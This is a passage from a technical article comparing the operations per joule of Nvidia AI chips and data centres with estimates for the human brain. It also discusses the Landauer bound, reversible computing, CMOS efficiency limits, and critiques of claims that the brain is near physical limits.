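Specifications often include an even higher speed marked "sparse", which applies to networks in which developers have set a fixed share of the weights to zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the rating still counts them. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists the sparse speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 3,958 teraFLOPS. The speed without sparsity is half that, according to the University of Tübingen's guide to the chip. All chip figures below are for ordinary "dense" arithmetic unless marked otherwise.

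### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the significant digits and some for the exponent. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values. A circuit multiplies much as a person does by hand, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the energy it uses grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need fewer wires.

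Four bits alone would be too coarse for most networks, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale and adds another scale for the whole array. Each block then takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia claims that accuracy is often within about 1% of that achieved with 8-bit arithmetic.

The next table shows how much the format matters. Its last column covers Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specifications, and its power draw of 1,800 to 2,300 watts comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much computing a civilisation's energy supply could support.

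| Number format | H100, trillion FLOPs per joule | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.096 | 0.001 | 0.014 to 0.018 |
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 to 9.7 |
| 4-bit | none | 10.7 | 15 to 19 |

The Blackwell Ultra performs more than 10,000 times as many operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, partly because of the physics of multiplication and partly because Nvidia devoted the chip's area to the formats that AI companies use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the chip's 64-bit speed fell to 1.39 teraFLOPS, from 40 in the original Blackwell. Its speed on 8-bit integers fell to about a fourteenth of the original's, so an "8-bit" figure is ambiguous unless the source specifies integers or floating-point numbers. The table uses floating-point.

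Supercomputers for scientific work still need 64-bit arithmetic, because small rounding errors can build up over the many steps of a simulation. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's supercomputers, scores them by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in that format. In June 2026 the most efficient machine on its list was KAIROS in Toulouse, at 73.3 billion FLOPs per joule. (Stiefel and Coggan's figures for Frontier imply 80 billion, more than this record, because they use the machine's theoretical peak instead of its benchmark score.)

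Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is nearly 700 times that of KAIROS but less than five times the Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak, so the choice of chip figure can make the brain look almost unreachable or nearly matched. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows are the fairer comparison, since Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for a synapse.

Comparing figures in different number formats also makes AI hardware look better than supercomputers. Nvidia describes its GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips, as "an exascale computer in a single rack". The rack passes an exaflop only in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and its 64-bit peak is 2.88 petaFLOPS. TOP500's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, achieved 2,198 petaFLOPS on the 64-bit benchmark. Matching that would take more than 760 of these racks, even at their theoretical peak.

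### Arithmetic and data movement

Bringing two numbers to a chip's arithmetic unit can take far more energy than multiplying them. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, gave widely used figures for an older generation of chip in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading two such numbers (64 bits) took 10 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 100 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and 1,300 to 2,600 from the main memory outside the chip.

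Those values are out of date, but a current chip's specifications allow a rough equivalent. At its 8-bit peak, a Blackwell Ultra has 0.56 picojoules available for each multiply-add, which must cover everything the chip does. Its main memory, called high-bandwidth memory, is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. If that memory uses 4 picojoules to deliver each bit, which is typical for this type, fetching one 8-bit weight takes 32 picojoules, nearly 60 times the energy available for the multiply-add that uses it. The chip can therefore reach its peak only by using each weight many times per fetch.

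An H100 cannot keep all of a large language model's weights close to its arithmetic units, so it has to fetch them from slower memory. As Olin-Ammentorp describes, the chip has 34 megabytes of registers, its fastest memory, and a 50-megabyte cache, while its high-bandwidth memory holds 80 gigabytes. A language model with ten billion 8-bit weights occupies 10 gigabytes, more than 100 times what fits in the registers and cache together. The fast memory needs six transistors per bit, and recent manufacturing processes have barely shrunk it. Some companies build chips around large amounts of fast memory, but large models can still be too big for it. Even the Cerebras CS-3, whose processor takes up an entire silicon wafer, may need external memory.

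### One user and many users

The cost of moving weights is highest when a chip serves a single user. Suppose a language model has 100 billion 8-bit weights and runs on one Blackwell Ultra, which reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory. For each token of the answer, the chip has to go through all the weights:

reading the weights: 100 gigabytes ÷ 8 terabytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs ÷ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 0.04 milliseconds

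The arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. A faster processor would barely shorten the user's wait, because the delay comes from the memory.

Batching solves much of this. If 100 people are using the model at once, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to the next token of all 100 answers. The operator pays for the reading once per batch and for the arithmetic once per user. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as:

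E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k ÷ b

Here b is the number of users in the batch, m is the energy each extra user adds, and k is the fixed energy of reading the weights. If the chip draws its full 1,400 watts throughout, k is 1,400 × 0.0125 = 17.5 joules and m is 1,400 × 0.00004 = 0.056 joules.

| Users in the batch | Energy per token, joules | FLOPs per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
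| 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.23 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 2.7 × 10¹² |

A chip rated at 3.6 trillion FLOPs per joule thus delivers only about 11 billion per joule when serving a single user, less than 1/300 of its rating. The first row somewhat understates the chip's efficiency because it assumes full power. At 4 picojoules per bit, reading memory at full speed takes only about 256 watts, and idle arithmetic units draw less power than busy ones. But the chip also uses energy just by being on, so serving a single user still takes much more energy than transferring the weights.

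The table understates the energy per token for larger batches because it omits the key-value cache, the data a language model stores about each conversation. The chip must read this data from memory for every new token and cannot share it between users. The Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 188 for the cache after the weights. If 100 users filled that space, the energy per token would rise from 0.23 to 0.56 joules. Long conversations therefore limit both the size of a batch and the savings from it.

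Measurements follow the same general pattern. In Olin-Ammentorp's plots of public benchmark results for 12 language models on Nvidia chips, energy per token falls as batches grow, until the extra work per user outweighs the savings. Larger batches make users wait longer for each token. Tom's Hardware describes the same trade-off in InferenceMAX, a benchmark of AI hardware, where serving many users at once gives the highest output per chip. The best batch size depends on how much delay the operator's customers will accept.

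Some work comes in batches anyway. A chip can process all the tokens of a user's question together, because it has the whole text from the start. Developers can also feed in many passages at once during training, when nobody is waiting for the next word. The brain has no equivalent of batching, but it runs efficiently without it because its synapses store the weights where they use them.

### From the chip to the data centre

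The chips take up less than half of an AI data centre's electricity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) account for about 40% of the power at peak operation. The rest goes to other processors in the servers, to networking, to cooling and to losses in the power supply. Epoch's estimate multiplies three overheads, which here start from the 1,400 watts of a Blackwell Ultra:

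chip and the rest of its server: 1,400 × 1.53 = 2,142 watts

with networking and other computing equipment: × 1.14 = 2,442 watts

with cooling, lighting and power losses: × 1.4 = 3,419 watts

The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Epoch averaged two industry estimates of PUE, 1.44 and 1.35, but the value at real sites varies with climate and cooling equipment. The other two factors come from Nvidia's specifications for the slightly older GB200 system, so they fit the Blackwell Ultra only approximately.

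Counting the power used by the whole site, not just the chip, lowers the Blackwell Ultra's efficiency from 10.7 to 4.4 trillion FLOPs per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, and from 3.6 to 1.5 trillion in 8-bit.

Both figures fall further in practice because chips run below their peak when they wait for memory or for results from other chips. Language models also need exponentials, which a Blackwell Ultra computes in separate units at about 11 trillion per second, over a thousand times slower than its 4-bit arithmetic. For well-run work, 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption, and the batching example reaches it with about 200 users. At that level the site delivers 1.8 trillion FLOPs per joule in 4-bit arithmetic or 0.59 trillion in 8-bit. These figures are slightly low because a partly idle chip draws less than its rated power.

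Sharma uses one trillion FLOPs per joule for real AI workloads in 2026, which falls between the two figures. He chose this round number to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time, so it does not independently confirm the calculation.

Utilisation can be much higher on work that suits these chips unusually well, such as solving linear equations. On this task, KAIROS, which uses Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, achieves about three-quarters of the H100's 64-bit peak of 96 billion FLOPs per joule, even though its score also includes the energy used by the rest of the machine. ROMEO-2025, a larger machine of identical design, scores slightly lower, which TOP500 attributes to its size.

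Nvidia's specifications imply a much higher efficiency for an entire site. They describe a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips and a 4-bit peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 14 trillion FLOPs per joule. That allows only 2,500 watts per chip, including overhead. If Sharma's wattage is right, Epoch's overheads would bring the requirement to at least 4,400 watts. The design may run its chips below their maximum power, or the 100 megawatts may exclude part of the overhead. The 14 trillion figure is also a manufacturer's peak, and efficiency would be lower in practice because the chips would not be fully utilised.

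### How fast efficiency improves

The operations per joule of leading AI chips have risen by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29% a year. Its main example is closer to the slower rate: Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an increase of 32% a year. A range of 30% to 40% a year is probably as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

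These rates are rated performance, since Epoch takes its figures mainly from manufacturers' data sheets. Epoch credits recent progress in AI chips to denser transistors, better designs and lower-precision arithmetic. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch. The main design improvement was the tensor core, which multiplies small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. A chip uses energy to read and interpret each instruction, so doing many multiplications per instruction reduces the energy needed for each one.

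Much of the recent gain in operations per joule seems to have come from lower precision. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, 16-bit operations per joule rose by only 5% to 12% a year, while 8-bit operations per joule rose by 28% to 36% a year. A user who moved from 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin gained over 50% a year. Sharma argues that Rubin's peak efficiency is not consistently higher than Blackwell's, but his 8-bit and 4-bit figures for Blackwell are about double what Nvidia's specifications imply. His argument holds only for 16-bit arithmetic if Nvidia's figures are used.

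AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits within about a decade, and Epoch sees little or no room to go lower. Future efficiency gains will therefore have to come mostly from better transistors, better chip design and moving data with less energy.

Data movement may already be improving faster than the peak ratings suggest. Rubin reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, 2.4 times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack, although the 4-bit peak per joule only about doubles. This is a projection for one model under conditions Nvidia chose, so typical gains are likely to be smaller. Epoch AI's *AI chips* offers more independent evidence, using an index that rates chips on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems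 that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both increases partly reflect the growing number of chips, but the difference between them suggests newer chips have improved more at real work than at raw arithmetic.

### The brain and the chip side by side

Olin-Ammentorp uses a 2023 survey of 170 accelerators. The chips in it that approach or exceed his lower estimate for the brain, 3.5 trillion synaptic operations per joule, mostly work with 4-bit and 8-bit integers. Extending the trend, he expects that within about a decade a multiplication on a chip will use no more energy than a synaptic operation. The comparison favours the chips, because manufacturers usually count a multiply-add as two operations. Counted that way, his range for the brain is 7 to 70 trillion operations per joule. The Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak still falls within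 that range, but its 8-bit peak is only half the lower end.

The wider range from Carlsmith's mechanistic method gives the brain between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, with a central figure of 5 × 10¹³. The last three columns below show the brain's figure divided by the chip's, so a number below 1 means the chip performs more operations per joule.

| Chip figure | FLOPs per joule | Brain at its lowest | Brain at the central figure | Brain at its highest |
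|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 4-bit peak | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit peak | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 0.05 | 5 | 470 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit peak | 3.6 × 10¹² | 0.14 | 14 | 1,400 |
| H100, 8-bit peak | 2.8 × 10¹² | 0.18 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit, whole site at 40% utilisation | 1.8 × 10¹² | 0.3 | 28 | 2,800 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit, whole site at 40% utilisation | 5.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 | 85 | 8,500 |
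| KAIROS, 64-bit benchmark | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 7 | 680 | 68,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit, whole site serving one user | 4.7 × 10⁹ | 110 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs 3 to 18 times as many operations per joule as the AI chips at their low-precision peaks, and 28 to 85 times as many as a busy data centre delivers. But that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which is more than the difference between a chip's peak and what a well-run data centre delivers. If the lowest estimate is right, modern AI hardware performs more operations per joule than the brain. Sharma puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead, but his range for the brain starts at Carlsmith's central estimate, so it leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

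The rows for whole sites are better compared with the whole body, and counting the body's 100 watts divides the brain's advantage by five. The brain is then 6 times as efficient as the busy data centre in 4-bit arithmetic, 17 times as efficient in 8-bit, and about 2,000 times as efficient as the data centre serving one user.

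## The Landauer bound and other physical limits

Any computer that erases information must give off a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in 1961, and it applies to brains as well as chips. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, while a Blackwell Ultra chip uses about 60 million times as much for one 4-bit multiply-add. Chips cannot come close to improving by that factor while they work as they do now.

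### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A one-bit memory is any physical system with two stable states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing it means putting it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015), a review, describes erasure as a change from two equally likely states to one known state. The entropy of the memory is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so halving that number lowers it:

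change in entropy = k ln 1 − k ln 2 = −k ln 2

By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, that takes heat of T times the gain:

heat released per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 310 kelvin, the temperature of the brain, this gives:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules

20 watts ÷ 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

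Sandberg's 2016 paper gives the brain an upper limit of 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second, based on a Landauer bound of only 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. This low value is probably a mistake, because the formula gives it if the logarithm of 2 is taken to base 10 instead of base e.

The Landauer bound applies to erasing a bit, not to reading or storing it. The physicist Charles Bennett established this while resolving an old puzzle, which *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025) retells. A single molecule bounces around a box. An observer notes which half it is in, slides a partition into the middle and lets the molecule push the partition back, which extracts kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings. Repeating this would apparently turn heat into work with no other effect, violating the second law of thermodynamics.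 Some physicists thought the measurement must use energy, but Bennett showed that measuring and recording can in principle use none. Erasing the record for the next round takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which cancels the gain.

### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the bound for about fifty years because the heat involved is so small. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) also describes the experiment. They stored one bit in the position of a single glass bead, two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser trap held the bead in one of two neighbouring wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards the chosen side and raised the barrier again.

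Experimenters calculated the heat from the movements of a trapped bead. As *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains, the heat over each short interval equals the force from the trap times the distance the bead moves, and adding up the intervals gives the heat for a whole cycle. The average heat fell towards kT ln 2 as the cycles became longer, and levelled off there.

One weakness of this test is that the erasure was only partial, as Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) point out in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. If the bead sometimes ends up in the wrong well, the experimenter has removed less than a full bit of uncertainty, and the minimum heat is lower. For a success rate p it is:

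kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)]

When erasing a bit succeeds 95% of the time, the minimum heat released is 71% of the full Landauer bound, so a careful test has to account for errors as well as heat.

Jun and his co-authors used a trap that tracks a particle and applies electrical forces to imitate any potential wells the experimenter chooses. This let them measure the work needed for erasure instead of the tiny amount of heat it releases. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) describes a later version that measured both at once.

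Other groups tested the bound on systems closer to real devices. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that the energy lost in erasing tiny magnetic islands agreed with the bound to within two standard deviations. Neri and López-Suárez (2016) came close to the bound with a micro-mechanical device and related the heat produced to the probability of error (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*).

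These results support the bound but do not show that a fast computer could get near it. The bead experiment reached the bound only in the limit of slow erasure, whereas a transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). *Quantum Thermodynamics* notes that, even in theory, the heat generally stays above the bound unless the surroundings are infinitely large. Carlsmith mentions some continuing controversy about the principle but finds that experts widely accept it.

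### What the bound leaves out

The Landauer bound sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit does not erase it. Real wires often use more energy than the arithmetic, but for reasons unrelated to the bound.

The Landauer bound sets no minimum energy for steps that can be undone. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the 81, it loses information, because many other pairs also add up to 81. If it also keeps the 58, it can recover the 23, so it has erased nothing.

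The bound also doesn't determine how many erasures a useful task requires. Carlsmith gives the example of factorising the product of two primes. Each such number has exactly one pair of prime factors, and multiplying them gives the number back, so in principle the task needs no erasures, even though it can take a vast amount of arithmetic.

Other physical limits on computing are even further from practice. Lloyd (2000) calculated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith sets the figure aside because he considers it uninformative about brains.

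### Reversible computing

Bennett's argument leads to a way around the bound, because a programmer can build any computation from steps whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the steps backwards. This returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything and leaves the copied answer intact.

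The method takes extra time and memory. In a long calculation, storing the intermediate results could take an enormous amount of memory, so Bennett devised a version in which the computer does a few steps, saves the result and reverses those steps before continuing. Carlsmith's understanding is that the overhead is manageable, something like a small multiple of the running time and circuit size.

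Building reversible hardware is much harder. An ordinary chip stores a bit as electric charge and loses most of the stored energy as heat when it discharges the transistor. A reversible chip has to move the charge gradually and recover the energy, an approach called adiabatic logic. Michael Frank, a specialist in the field, told Carlsmith that the biggest challenge is the trade-off between energy loss and speed. Another difficulty, according to Christiano, is that a reversible computer has to work with whatever state a component is in, while an ordinary one can spend energy to force the component into a known state.

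Reversible logic also saves little until other losses are small. Jess Riedel, a physicist Carlsmith consulted, said that switching is not worth it while a chip still loses thousands of kT per operation.

Yanagida and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that conventional logic uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit operation, some 350,000 times the Landauer bound at room temperature. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their forecast because such designs would require current chips to be substantially redesigned. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips still use conventional, irreversible logic, so the efficiency figures for AI hardware in 2025 and 2026 do not include any gains from reversible computing.

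### From 20 watts to a ceiling on FLOP/s

Carlsmith's limit method uses the Landauer bound to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. It starts from the 7 × 10²¹ bits per second that the brain could erase if it used all 20 watts for erasure, rather than from synapses or neurons, as his mechanistic method does. The 20-watt figure is generous, because housekeeping tasks such as making proteins take perhaps 25% to 40% of the energy.

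Converting bit erasures into FLOPs requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits, and the circuit's intermediate steps erase more. Hänninen and colleagues (2011), whom Carlsmith cites, found that the most efficient digital multiplier they examined erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. Existing chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors.

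| Assumption about one FLOP | Bits erased | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| It erases a single bit | 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| It loses one 8-bit number | 8 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| It uses the best 8-bit digital multiplier | 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| It switches 3,000 transistors once each | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Every ceiling in the table is well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, so the method matters mainly for the highest estimates. The detailed neuron model's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP/s is more than 100 times the highest ceiling, which is in the first row. The seven-layer network's estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is below that ceiling but above the others.

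Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, because the brain may not perform anything like FLOPs. He returns to his comparison with bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, we can infer very little from the mortar about how many bricks would match it.

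The ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ holds only if the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and if one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. Riedel and another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected both to be true. Riedel argued that perception consists largely of discarding information, since the brain must reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to a simple answer, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Christiano was less sure that erasure is the default, since evolution might have used reversible operations from the start if cells could perform them.

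Carlsmith finds evidence about the brain's hardware more persuasive. A reversible computer needs parts that lose almost no energy, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. The brain's fuel also comes in large units, with one molecule of ATP releasing about 25 kT, some 36 times the Landauer bound. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

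That argument is stronger, but it hardly depends on Landauer's bound. It compares the brain's energy use directly with the amount of useful computing the brain might do, without counting erased bits, so kT ln 2 has no special status. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because his other methods mostly point to much lower numbers.

### How far brains and chips are from the bound

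Olin-Ammentorp's range of 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule equals 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The table compares this with the energy per multiply-add on Nvidia chips at peak speed.

| Operation | Joules | Multiple of the bound at 310 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operation | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 million to 100 million |
| 4-bit multiply-add, Blackwell Ultra | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 63 million |
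| 8-bit multiply-add, Blackwell Ultra | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 190 million |
| 16-bit multiply-add, V100 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 2 billion |

These multiples overstate the room for improvement because they compare a whole operation with the erasure of one bit. By Hänninen's formula, an efficient 4-bit digital multiplier erases 128 bits, so its Landauer minimum is 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Blackwell Ultra uses about 500,000 times that minimum, not 63 million times. The same correction is impossible for a synapse because nobody knows how many bits a synaptic operation erases.

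The corrected figure agrees with Carlsmith's estimate that digital computers dissipate 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer bound for each bit they erase. He cites projections that progress will level off at 10³ to 10⁵ times the bound. A practical machine also has to keep its bits reliable, move them along wires and work quickly, all of which takes energy beyond the bound.

Some biological processes come much closer to the Landauer bound. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found that cells build proteins from genetic instructions at only about ten times the bound. A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, or 6 × 10¹⁰ kT. David Wolpert, another of Carlsmith's experts, described the neuron as very complicated machinery for propagating a single bit. That comparison understates what the neuron does, since the spike delivers its bit to thousands of synapses.

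### The limit for ordinary transistors

Ho and colleagues estimate how far the present technology can go. Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of complementary transistors. The paper adds the energy used by the transistors for each 4-bit FLOP to the energy used by the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

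Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes at a given voltage. The paper leaves out leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors, because newer transistor designs have made it small.

| Input | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | A reliable bit needs roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth may switch; control circuits add more |
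| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads | The upper value has barely changed since 2007 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Wires shrink along with transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Chips now run at about 0.7 |

Repeated random sampling from these ranges gives a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The paper's printed range for the wires matches its inputs only if the voltage is not squared. This makes little difference to the result, since the middle of every range gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ with the square and 4 × 10¹⁵ without it.

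The resulting limit is still about 70,000 times the Landauer bound per FLOP. To compare it with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so they divide the limit by 16. The adjusted limit allows a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency over the H100, and they estimate a 50% chance that progress stops before reaching it.

Later chips have used up only a little of this headroom. In 16-bit arithmetic, about 160-fold remains for the Blackwell Ultra and 130- to 170-fold for Rubin. In 4-bit arithmetic, more remains, about 440-fold for the Blackwell Ultra and 250- to 310-fold for Rubin, because going from 16 bits to 4 has improved these chips' efficiency by a factor of six to nine instead of the assumed 16. If efficiency keeps growing by 30% to 40% a year, which is doubtful without further cuts in precision, chips would reach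 the 4-bit limit 16 to 22 years after Rubin.

If the limit is right, ordinary transistors could eventually perform about 90 times as many FLOPs per joule as the brain does on Carlsmith's central estimate. If the top of his mechanistic range is right, they would only roughly match the brain. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue chips, reversible chips and chips that compute inside their memory, so neither comparison covers them.

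### The claim that the brain runs at 79% of the limit

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reach a far higher figure for the brain. They propose that groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of spikes, and they calculate that a brain organised this way could hold 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, or 6 × 10¹⁹ bits. They convert this storage into computing power by assuming that the brain goes through all of it every 50 milliseconds, and that each FLOP involves three 64-bit numbers:

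6 × 10¹⁹ bits ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05 seconds) = 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

They then assume that each FLOP erases 128 bits:

6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 2.37 watts

This is 79% of the 3 watts they say the brain spends on computing and communication, and 12% of the brain's full 20 watts.

The arithmetic is correct, but the storage figure is not credible because it assumes that the brain can distinguish spike times down to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which Ma and Guo describe as the physical limit of time. A spike lasts about a millisecond. Ma and Guo's simulations use steps of 0.01 milliseconds, and at that resolution the timing of a spike within a 20-millisecond window carries about 11 bits instead of 138.

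The result also depends on grouping neurons into four nested layers. Ma and Guo's more conservative storage estimate, which omits the nesting but still assumes Planck-time resolution, is 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Using this estimate in the same equations lowers the efficiency from 79% to less than 0.1%.

Ma and Guo's second estimate of the brain's computing power, 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, assumes that every neuron fires 2,000 times a second. By Lennie's figures, that is over a thousand times the rate the brain's energy supply allows.

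They argue that 2.37 watts is close to 3 watts and that this supports their model. But the 2.37 watts is calculated from the model, and no experiment has measured how many bits the brain erases. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the same 128 bits per FLOP, the minimum power is 0.0004 watts, or about 0.01% of the 3 watts.

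## Is the brain close to the best efficiency that can be built?

Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes a much better case than Ma and Guo do that the brain is near a physical limit. Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best energy efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its size. He was partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who expects AI to improve itself very quickly. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

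Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watts and its synapses another 0.1 to 1 watts. He takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the sum of these minimums. At 20 watts the range would be 10 to 100 times, so "about one order of magnitude" is at the end of his range most favourable to the brain.

Both parts depend on how much energy a reliable bit takes, what a synapse does and how much energy a wire must lose. Critics on LessWrong disputed all three. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, April 2023) offered money for serious checks of the physics, and much of the debate took place in its comments.

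### The energy of a reliable bit

Physicists measure energies this small in electronvolts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains moving through a potential difference of one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Landauer bound at room temperature is about 0.02 eV per erased bit.

Cannell argues that no fast computer can work at 0.02 eV, because heat makes particles jump at random and would keep flipping the bits. An energy barrier of height E between the 0 and the 1 makes such jumps rarer:

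chance of error ≈ e^(−E ÷ kT)

At 0.02 eV the error rate is nearly one half, so the bit is useless. At 0.1 eV it is one or two in a hundred, and at 1 eV roughly 1 in 10¹⁷. A chip with billions of transistors, each switching up to a billion times a second, needs an error rate like the one at 1 eV. Cannell therefore uses about 1 eV for a reliable bit, around 55 times the Landauer bound.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine can use a high energy barrier without turning all of the barrier's energy into heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, but DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank assumes a total loss in only one section and explains in the next that a machine can recover part of the energy. The unavoidable loss would then stay near 0.02 eV, however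 reliable the bit is.

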